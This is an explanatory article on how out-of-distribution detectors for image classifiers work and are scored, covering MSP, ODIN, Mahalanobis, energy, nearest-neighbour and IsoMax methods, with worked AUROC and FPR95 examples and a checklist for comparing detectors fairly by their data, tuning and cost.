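# Fair comparison of out-of-distribution detectors that differ in data, tuning and cost

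## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assigns one of those classes to any picture, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a car "cat" or "dog". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching pictures that belong to none of the trained classes. A detector should accept pictures that do belong to them, which are called in-distribution (ID), and flag the rest so that, for example, a doctor can look at an unusual scan or a vehicle can switch to another sensor.

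Researchers define OOD slightly differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, counts a dog as OOD if its breed was missing from the training photographs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the field's main benchmark, considers only the class, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID. Most of the experiments use this class-based definition.

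### Where a classifier's confidence comes from

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The numbers in the late layers are called the image's features and are a kind of summary of it. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

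Logits can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss is −log *p* for the correct class, so if the first class is correct, the loss is −log 0.84, or about 0.17. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce this loss over the whole training set.

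Softmax only compares logits with one another, so it doesn't measure whether the image belongs to any of the classes. Subtracting 7 from each logit in the example gives −3, −5 and −6 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The class probabilities must also add up to one, with no share for "none of these". An image with little evidence for any class can therefore still get a probability of 84% for one of them, if the evidence for the others is even weaker.

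Training makes this worse. Doubling the logits in the example to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises its probability from 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, point out that larger logits therefore keep reducing the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. They tracked the size of the logits through training and found that it grew on OOD images as well as ID ones. In one of their examples, an ID image and an OOD image both got a softmax probability of 1.0.

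There is also a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved it in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input (plus a constant). If an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights, the gaps between the logits then grow without limit and the top probability approaches 1. Pixel values are bounded, so a photograph cannot be scaled up forever, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It does show that confidence need not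 fall with distance from the training data.

### The detection score and the oldest baseline

A detector computes a number for each input, called the detection score, and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Some papers define the score so that high means OOD and others so that high means ID, which only changes the direction of the inequality. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples.

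The simplest score is the softmax probability of the predicted class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when they proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The detector accepts an input if its largest probability is high and flags it if not. Given the last few paragraphs, this looks like a poor idea, and Hendrycks and Gimpel knew about the problem. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

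They observed that a detector only needs OOD inputs to score differently from in-distribution ones. A confidence of 91% on noise is misleading, but if real digits usually get 99%, a threshold between the two still separates many of them. They tested this on images, text and speech, and OOD inputs did tend to score lower. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that was still "nontrivial to surpass" five years later.

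MSP also matters here because it needs little beyond a trained classifier. It uses no extra data or retraining, has no settings apart from the threshold, and doesn't change the classifier's speed or accuracy.

### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Plain accuracy is a bad way to grade a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report two other measures.

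AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". Each possible threshold gives one point on this curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a randomly drawn ID input, so random scoring gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses only one threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Some papers report TNR@TPR95, which is 100% minus FPR95.

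Suppose MSP gives these scores to five ID and five OOD images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

To compute AUROC, we compare every ID image with every OOD image, which gives 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 score above all five OOD images. Those at 0.95 and 0.90 score above four each, because the OOD image at 0.96 scores higher, and the one at 0.60 scores above three. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 84%.

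FPR95 uses the threshold at which the detector accepts at least 95% of ID images. Accepting four of the five ID images would be only 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, which lowers the threshold to 0.60. Two of the five OOD images, with scores of 0.96 and 0.70, also pass, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

The two measures can change by quite different amounts. If the weakest ID score drops from 0.60 to 0.35, as it might for a badly lit photograph, AUROC falls from 84% to 76%. FPR95 doubles to 80%, because the threshold has to drop to keep that image and so accepts two more OOD images. Real test sets have thousands of images, so a single one cannot have this effect, but a few hundred hard ones can. Wei and colleagues ran MSP on a classifier of everyday objects, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs, and got an AUROC of 93.48% with an FPR95 of 50.33%. An AUROC above 90% is excellent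 on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer and themselves call debatable, but the detector still accepted about half of the house numbers as ID.

Papers also disagree about which class is "positive", which can mislead anyone comparing their figures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat ID as positive in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in the second version. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pair in the same order. FPR95 does change. With OOD as positive, it becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy set, the detector must then flag everything that scores up to 0.96,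 including three of the five ID images, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

### The data sets and OpenOOD

Nearly every experiment uses some of the same few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, which makes it harder. SVHN, the set of house numbers, usually serves as OOD data for the CIFAR sets. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 has 200 of those classes, for researchers with less computing power.

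For years, researchers chose their own pairs of ID and OOD sets for each paper, sometimes the ones on which their method did well. OpenOOD, an attempt to end this practice, is a shared code base with fixed data splits and reimplementations of published methods. It sorts the OOD test sets into near-OOD, whose images closely resemble the ID images and are supposed to be hard to detect, and far-OOD, whose images resemble them only slightly and are supposed to be easy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near-OOD for each other because both come from the same larger pool of pictures and show the same sort of objects, so only the classes differ. The maintainers also removed overlapping images, such as 1,203 in Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class set of small photographs) that were too close to images in CIFAR. The table lists the groups in version 1.5 and the AUROC that Zhang and colleagues measured for MSP.

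| Classifier trained on | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | MSP AUROC, near / far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 (scenes) | 88.03 / 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four | 80.27 / 77.76 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO (both objects outside ImageNet-1K) | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, OpenImage-O (mixed photographs) | 83.34 / 90.13 |
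| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | the same three | 76.02 / 85.23 |

On CIFAR-100, the far group was harder for MSP than the near group. Zhang and colleagues assigned the groups for the CIFAR sets by what the pictures show, and strange-looking pictures are not necessarily easy for a detector. ImageNet's thousand varied classes make "similar" hard to define, so they assigned its groups by how well detectors performed, which makes the far group easier more or less by construction. The labels are useful, but they are a convention. Yang and colleagues put Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, in the near group for a digit classifier, while Valdenegro-Toro lists it as far.

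OpenOOD also repeats the training. A network starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different classifiers, and a detector may work better with one than the other. The first version of OpenOOD reported a single run. Version 1.5 trains three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and reports the mean and standard deviation, but it trains only once on ImageNet-1K. For MSP on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the standard deviation is a quarter of a point. For OpenGAN, a detector that learns from artificially generated examples, it is more than 15 points on far-OOD, so a single run would be a very unreliable measure of its performance.

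Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) report similar near-OOD results in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They trained the same type of network five times with cross-entropy and measured near-OOD AUROCs of 88.23%, 80.94% and 83.54% on the three smaller benchmarks, all within a point of the MSP figures above. Their far-OOD figure on CIFAR-100 differed more, by 2.7 points. They scored inputs by the entropy of the softmax probabilities (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes), which is closely related to MSP but not the same, so their study is not an exact replication.

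GitPedia's *OpenOOD* (2021), a page generated automatically from the project's code repository and last refreshed in June 2026, still lists version 1.5, from June 2023, as the latest release, although OpenOOD now supports more than 60 methods. The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has one table for each of the four ID sets above and two "full-spectrum" tables, in which corrupted or restyled pictures of the ImageNet classes also count as ID. Researchers still use OpenOOD. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes comparison figures from the leaderboard, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD's trained CIFAR classifiers, though it adds two other benchmarks.

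### Equal scores, unequal means

In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, two detectors nearly tie on near-OOD AUROC. The maximum logit score, which works like MSP but takes the largest logit and skips the softmax, reached 81.05% on an ordinary classifier. MixOE reached 80.95%, and the gap is smaller than its own variation between runs. But MixOE is a training method that also learns from outlier data, in this case pictures from 597 additional classes, and its classifier was right on 75.13% of ID images, against 77.25% for the ordinary one. AUROC alone makes the two detectors look equally good, so anyone comparing them fairly must also decide how to count the extra pictures and the two lost points of accuracy.

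## What can a detector need beyond an ordinary trained classifier?

The extra pictures and the lost accuracy in the MixOE example are different sorts of cost. A developer must have the pictures before training starts, whereas the lower accuracy comes with the finished classifier. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, sort detectors along these lines. They distinguish two special requirements (tuning and additional data) from two side effects (inefficient inference or detection, and a drop in classification accuracy). Inference means running the trained network on a new input, and tuning means choosing a method's settings by trying several values. They rate eight published approaches:

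| Approach | What it does | Needs tuning | Needs extra data | Slow inference or detection | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Rescales the logits and alters the image slightly before scoring it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mahalanobis | Measures how far the image's features lie from each class | yes | no | yes | no |
| ACET | Trains on adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the network) | yes | no | no | yes |
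| Outlier Exposure | Trains on outlier data | no | yes | no | no |
| Generalized ODIN | Trains a network with a different final layer, then alters the image as ODIN does | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gram matrices | Looks for unusual patterns of activity inside the network | no | no | yes | no |
| Scaled Cosine | Trains a network whose final layer compares directions instead of sizes | no | no | no | yes |
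| Energy-based | Combines all the logits into one score | yes | yes | no | no |

The original table also has two rows for versions of IsoMax, a training loss that Macêdo helped to develop, both with "no" in all four columns. An approach gets a "yes" for accuracy if its classifier is ever more than one percent less accurate than the same network with ordinary training. The speed column covers both slow class prediction and slow detection. With Gram matrices, for instance, only the detection is slow.

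ODIN and Mahalanobis have identical rows, but they need quite different things.

### ODIN: two adjustments and a search

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which is designed to improve on MSP without retraining the classifier. ODIN still uses the largest softmax probability as its score, but makes two adjustments before computing it.

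One is to divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and larger values make the probabilities more even. ODIN usually uses T = 1000. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, this lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.334, just above the one third that equal probabilities would give. Detection depends only on how inputs rank, and the temperature can change that ranking.

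Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, while an OOD picture gets 5, 2 and 2. The ordinary softmax gives the dog 0.88 and the OOD picture 0.91, although the dog should score higher. At a temperature of T = 1000, the dog does score higher, with 0.3347 against 0.3340. The ordinary softmax score depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, which is small for the dog because dogs look like cats. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the OOD picture.

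Liang and colleagues found that this average gap tends to be larger for ID images in real networks. Raising T above about 100 made little further difference. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* contrasts these high temperatures with the much milder ones used in confidence calibration.

The other adjustment changes the image itself:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\right)$$

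Here ŷ is the predicted class. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓ gives how fast the log of the score rises as that pixel's value increases. ODIN moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the score. An adversarial attack uses the same method to lower the score of the correct class.

Every image's score goes up, so this helps only if ID images gain more than OOD ones. For small ε, the log of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues found that when an ID image and an OOD image start with the same score, the ID image tends to have the larger gradient, so its score rises more.

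The computation has three steps:

1. A forward pass through the network gives the predicted class and its score.
2. A backward pass, from the output back to the pixels, gives the gradient.
3. A second forward pass gives the score of the altered image.

ODIN alters the image before scoring it, which an ordinary prediction doesn't require. Macêdo and Ludermir put ODIN's total time and energy at four or more times that of an ordinary prediction. Almost all of the extra time comes from altering the image, because temperature scaling adds almost no computation. Accuracy doesn't change, because the classifier can still use the original image for its prediction.

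Tuning ODIN means choosing T and ε. Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations, using 10 temperatures and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination with the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested on the rest. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this gives a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the chosen values ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038. The "yes" under tuning therefore means that ODIN needs a sample of the same OOD data it will face in the test.

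In one of its best results, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3%, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet as OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, which is harder, FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 47.2%. When Zhang and colleagues tuned on OOD classes that don't appear in the test, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.87%, lower than MSP's 88.03%.

### Mahalanobis: distances, layers and a fitted regression

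Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the network's features instead of its probabilities. After training, they run the training images through the network once more and compute the average feature vector of each class, μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, which describes how features spread around their class average. A new image x with features f(x) gets the score

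$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)$$

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so an image far from every class gets a low score. The matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts the distance for the features' usual spread. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1. An image 2 units from the class average has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1 if it differs along the first feature, but 2²/1 = 4 if it differs along the second, which varies less.

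The theoretical case for this score is a little weak. If the features of each class followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian, but other distributions can produce softmax probabilities too. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, statistically tested the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption. The distance can still be useful if the assumption is only roughly right. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to its nearest class gave about the same accuracy as the softmax.

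So far the method has no settings to tune and needs only one forward pass. Lee and colleagues then add two techniques. One alters the image as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises M(x). The other, the feature ensemble, computes a score M_ℓ at several layers ℓ of the network and adds them up with weights:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

The weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression, a simple model trained here to separate ID images from OOD images, so the method now needs OOD examples. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images of each kind, and also tried adversarial examples in place of the OOD images. The full method alters the image separately for each layer, which requires a backward pass and another forward pass per layer.

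Their breakdown for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as OOD inputs, puts a value on each technique:

| Method | OOD images caught when 95% of ID images pass (%) |
|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47 |
| ODIN | 86.55 |
| Mahalanobis, basic | 54.51 |
| Mahalanobis with altered images | 92.26 |
| Mahalanobis with feature ensemble | 91.45 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42 |

The basic score beat MSP, but it beat ODIN only with at least one of the extra techniques. Either technique alone gave most of the gain. These results come from one pair of datasets, and the tuning images came from the same OOD set as the test images.

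The ensemble did much worse in OpenOOD, where it trailed the basic score on all four ID datasets, for both near-OOD and far-OOD. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the basic score reached an AUROC of 84.20% and the ensemble 60.43%. Zhang and colleagues used different networks and different tuning data from Lee and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that needs nothing but the logits:

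$$E(x) = -T \log \left(e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}\right)$$

Low energy means the image looks in-distribution. With T = 1, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an energy of −4.17. If all three logits fall by 7, the softmax probabilities stay the same but the energy rises to 2.83. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

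Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training distribution. Cross-entropy training alone can't guarantee this, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss, so the case for energy is mainly experimental. Energy cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six OOD sets, but raised AUROC by only one point. Zhang and colleagues found that energy clearly beat MSP on ImageNet-1K far-OOD (89.47% against 85.23% AUROC) but not on CIFAR-10 near-OOD (87.58% against 88.03%).

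The temperature can be tuned, but Liu and colleagues found that values above 1 made detection worse, so they fixed it at 1 and call the score "parameter-free".

### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing a new image with the training images directly. They scale each feature vector to length 1, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and measure the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image:

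$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A large distance means that the image is probably OOD. Using the kth nearest neighbour, such as the 50th, instead of the closest one makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images. Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this method's average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis, 38.02% for energy and 57.67% for MSP.

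This method has to store the features of the whole training set. With 512 features for each CIFAR-10 training image, that is 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. For the same features, the basic Mahalanobis score needs ten class averages and one 512-by-512 matrix, or about 267,000 numbers.

The detector also has to search this store for every new image. Sun and colleagues report that a fast search library kept their ImageNet detector about as quick as the methods they compared it with. The search can take more computation in other applications. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses nearest neighbours to find unfamiliar objects in road scenes, which means comparing many locations in each picture. The amount of computation there depends on the number of stored features and the size and resolution of the new picture's features.

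### ReAct and ASH

ReAct and ASH change the features before the final layer turns them into logits. Zhang and colleagues describe each in a sentence. ReAct limits how large any feature can get:

$$h_i' = \min(h_i, c)$$

ASH removes a large share of the features and simplifies the rest. The removal step sets every feature below a cutoff t to zero:

$$h_i' = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } h_i \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

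One version of ASH then gives all the remaining features the same value, chosen to keep the total the same as before the removal. Suppose the features are 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 6.3. ReAct with c = 2 turns them into 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, so a single huge feature can no longer dominate the logits. ASH, removing half of the features, turns them into 0, 0, 4.0 and 4.0. Both methods then compute the logits from the new features and can use the energy of those logits as the score.

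Neither method retrains the network, and the classifier can keep the original features for its predictions. But someone has to choose a setting for each method, the limit c for ReAct and the share to remove for ASH. Zhang and colleagues found both methods very strong on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, with AUROCs of 93.67% for ReAct and 95.74% for ASH. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, however, ASH reached 75.27%, almost 13 points below MSP.

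### How much of the network each method can see

These methods also differ in how much access to the network they need, which matters when the classifier belongs to someone else. MSP needs only the class probabilities. Energy needs the logits, and nearest neighbours needs the late features. ReAct and ASH need those features too, and must be able to run the final layer on altered versions of them. ODIN needs gradients. The full Mahalanobis method needs gradients, access to several intermediate layers, and labelled training images to compute the class averages.

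Suppose a company offers a classifier as an online service that returns only probabilities. A customer could still apply ODIN's temperature, because for each input the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits minus a constant, and subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The customer could not compute the energy, because it is the negative of that constant, which can't be recovered from the probabilities.

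### Other ways to classify detectors

OpenOOD groups methods by when they act. Zhang and colleagues list 20 post-hoc methods, 10 that change the training without outlier data, 4 that train with outlier data, and 6 forms of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the ID images). The grouping is easy to apply, and a developer can see from it right away whether a finished classifier is enough.

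However, methods in the same group can require very different amounts of work. In the post-hoc group, MSP only takes one number from the classifier's output, ODIN needs a backward pass, and OpenGAN trains an additional network on the classifier's features. All of them leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

The 2021 table does not include data augmentation, which can improve a classifier's accuracy as well as its OOD detection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AugMix, which blends images with altered copies of themselves, raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 76.18% to 77.63% and the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%.

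Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from what an ideal detector would be like. They want it to work without any OOD examples ("zero-shot"), to have no settings that depend on the OOD data, to generalise to many kinds of OOD input, and to cope with distorted images. Their table rates eight methods on the first three criteria:

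| Method | Dependence on settings | Generalises | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | high | no | no |
| Mahalanobis | high | no | no |
| Outlier Exposure | low | yes | no |
| Geometric | low | yes | yes |
| CSI (ensemble) | low | yes | yes |
| SSD | none | yes | yes |
| Gram matrices | none | no | yes |
| Their own method | none | yes | yes |

Geometric, CSI, SSD and the method from Mohseni and colleagues all train the network on additional tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The three levels in the table's first column are more informative than a plain yes or no. But the "generalises" criterion describes how well a detector performs, not what it needs. Gram matrices fail it because their AUROC with a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 99.50% on house numbers to 79.01% on CIFAR-100. Because the table mixes needs with performance, it can't be used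 to study how much each need improves detection. It also omits speed and classification accuracy, although Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes longer to train and uses a lot of memory.

Both this table and the one by Macêdo and Ludermir give a perfect row to the method their creators were proposing, though Mohseni and colleagues say theirs isn't meant as a ranking. Researchers probably care most about the drawbacks they set out to remove, so the perfect rows are a good reason to check the columns but no sign of bad faith.

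### Does the 2021 table hold up?

The clearest mistake is in the energy row, where Macêdo and Ludermir mark energy-based detection as needing both tuning and extra data. That is true of the version that Liu and colleagues fine-tune on outlier data, which has a loss weight and two further settings, but not of the plain energy score. Liu and colleagues list the two versions separately in their results, and so does *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant disease classifiers.

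The plain score should have "no" in all four columns, like IsoMax. Macêdo and Ludermir seem to accept part of this, since they suggest that adding the energy score to their method could improve detection without any tuning.

Each row describes a paper, but a paper can contain several methods. Macêdo and Ludermir explain in a footnote that by "Mahalanobis" they mean the full version. The basic score needs no tuning and no backward pass, so its row would look quite different. Similarly, ODIN with T fixed at 1000 and ε at 0 would need neither a search nor a second forward pass. Sun and colleagues test nearest neighbours on an ordinary network and on one trained with a different loss. With the different loss, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 falls from 29.15% to 11.07%, but the network trains for 500 passes over the data instead of 100. If both versions shared one row for "nearest neighbours", readers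 could wrongly conclude that a single version has both the shorter training and the lower error.

The tuning column is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as tuning. Macêdo and Ludermir mark Outlier Exposure as needing none, but its loss has a weight that determines how much the outlier data count. Mohseni and colleagues rate the method's dependence on settings as "low" instead of "none" because someone has to choose the outlier data.

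The "no" for whether Outlier Exposure needs tuning can reasonably be defended. IsoMax also has a constant, and Macêdo and Ludermir argue that it doesn't need tuning because they keep it at ten for every dataset and network. The same argument applies to Outlier Exposure if it works with one fixed weight everywhere. So a method can have a setting that doesn't need tuning, but whether one fixed value is enough should be tested on new data.

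The two tables also differ in how they treat tuning on ID data alone. Generalized ODIN is tuned without OOD examples, but Macêdo and Ludermir still mark it as needing tuning. Mohseni and colleagues choose the weights in their loss automatically with ID validation data, and they rate its dependence as "none". Both ratings make sense, since a search for settings takes effort even when the data are easy to get, but OOD examples are much harder to get than ID ones. A comparison should therefore record tuning on ID data and tuning on OOD data separately.

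The table also has no column for the stored training features that nearest-neighbour methods need, or for access to the network's internals. Its most important omission is retraining, which ACET, Outlier Exposure, Generalized ODIN and Scaled Cosine all require, while ODIN, basic Mahalanobis and the plain energy score work on a classifier that is already trained.

Macêdo and Ludermir argue for ignoring this because developers usually have their own data and must train or fine-tune a network anyway, so a different loss adds little work. They contrast this with a slow detector, which takes extra time every time it runs, perhaps millions of times. Their argument is convincing for a developer who is about to train a network, but not for one who has downloaded a large classifier and can't retrain it. Zhang and colleagues had to leave three training methods (CSI, VOS and NPOS) out of some or all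 of their ImageNet experiments because their computers couldn't handle the training.

### A fuller checklist

Each row of a comparison should describe one exact version of a method, with its settings and training procedure, because versions with the same name can have different requirements.

| Item | Yes-or-no or quantity? | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier data in training | Yes or no, then a quantity | Source, number of images and classes, overlap with the test classes | MixOE: pictures from 597 classes |
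| OOD examples for tuning | Yes or no, then a quantity | Number of images, and whether they come from the test datasets | ODIN: 1,000 images from each test dataset |
| Adversarial examples | Yes or no | Whether the method uses them in training or in tuning | Mahalanobis: a substitute for OOD tuning images |
| Search over settings | Quantity | Number of combinations tried, including those tried on ID data alone | ODIN: 210; energy: none |
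| Retraining | Yes or no, then a quantity | Extra training time and memory | Nearest neighbours with the different loss: 500 passes instead of 100 |
| Additional fitted model | Yes or no | What it learns from | Full Mahalanobis: a regression on ID and OOD images |
| Access to the network | Yes or no for each part | Probabilities, logits, features, intermediate layers, gradients | Energy: logits only |
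| Stored data | Quantity | Amount kept after training | Nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10: 25.6 million numbers |
| Cost of detection | Quantity | Extra time, memory and passes for each input | ODIN: one backward and one more forward pass |
| Accuracy on ID inputs | Quantity, up or down | Difference from the same network with ordinary training | MixOE on CIFAR-100: down 2.12 points |

The yes-or-no items can rule a method out, however well it performs. A developer who can't get gradients, for example, can't use full ODIN. The quantities are matters of degree, so ruling a method out on them requires a cutoff that depends on the application. Macêdo and Ludermir's cutoff of one percent for accuracy may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but too generous for reading medical scans. A detector that takes four times as long may be unusable in a moving car but acceptable for a scan that a doctor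 will read the next day.

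## How does a turnkey detector work, and does it beat add-ons?

IsoMax, a training loss with "no" in all four columns of the 2021 table, is a good test case for turnkey detection. David Macêdo and colleagues at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil developed it in papers from 2019 to 2022. A developer replaces the usual loss with IsoMax, trains the classifier in the ordinary way, and has a detector as soon as training ends. The group split its results into "fair" tables, in which every method works under the same restrictions, and "unfair" tables, in which competing methods may work under fewer restrictions.

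### From "turnkey" to "seamless"

By June 2020, the group's vocabulary had changed, and the subtitle of *Isotropic Maximization Loss and Entropic Score* (2019) described its detection as "Accurate, Fast, Scalable, Turnkey, and Native". The abstract doesn't define these words, but it lists things the method doesn't use, including outlier data, adversarial training and additional classifiers.

*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (journal version; Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) calls a method turnkey if it needs no outlier data and no procedure beyond ordinary training. Accuracy and speed are separate criteria. The paper uses the term a bit loosely. One table labels ACET turnkey because it doesn't tune its settings on adversarial examples after training, but the text lists it among the methods with settings to tune for every network and dataset.

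The journal version's subtitle uses the word "seamless", which Macêdo and Ludermir define as having no special requirements and no side effects, so the term covers all four columns. Macêdo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022), keeps the term and the division into fair and unfair scenarios, and adds a third loss called DisMax.

The journal version also uses "add-on", but for any technique that can be applied on top of either the ordinary loss or IsoMax, such as ODIN or Outlier Exposure, rather than for IsoMax's competitors. IsoMax alone could therefore do better than an ordinary classifier with an add-on, or it could be the better base for an add-on. The experiments test both possibilities.

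### Distances instead of ordinary logits

In an ordinary classifier, the final layer multiplies the features f(x) by a set of weights for each class and adds a constant. The logit for "dog" keeps growing as the features move further in the dog direction, even far beyond any dog in the training set. IsoMax instead gives each class j a prototype p_j, which is a point in the space of features, and uses the negative distance to that point as the logit:

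$$z_j = -\lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert$$

The classifier predicts the class with the nearest prototype. The prototypes are ordinary weights that all start at zero and are trained with the rest of the network. IsoMax is short for "isotropy maximization". The group calls a loss isotropic if it depends on the features only through their distances to the prototypes, so that no direction is special.

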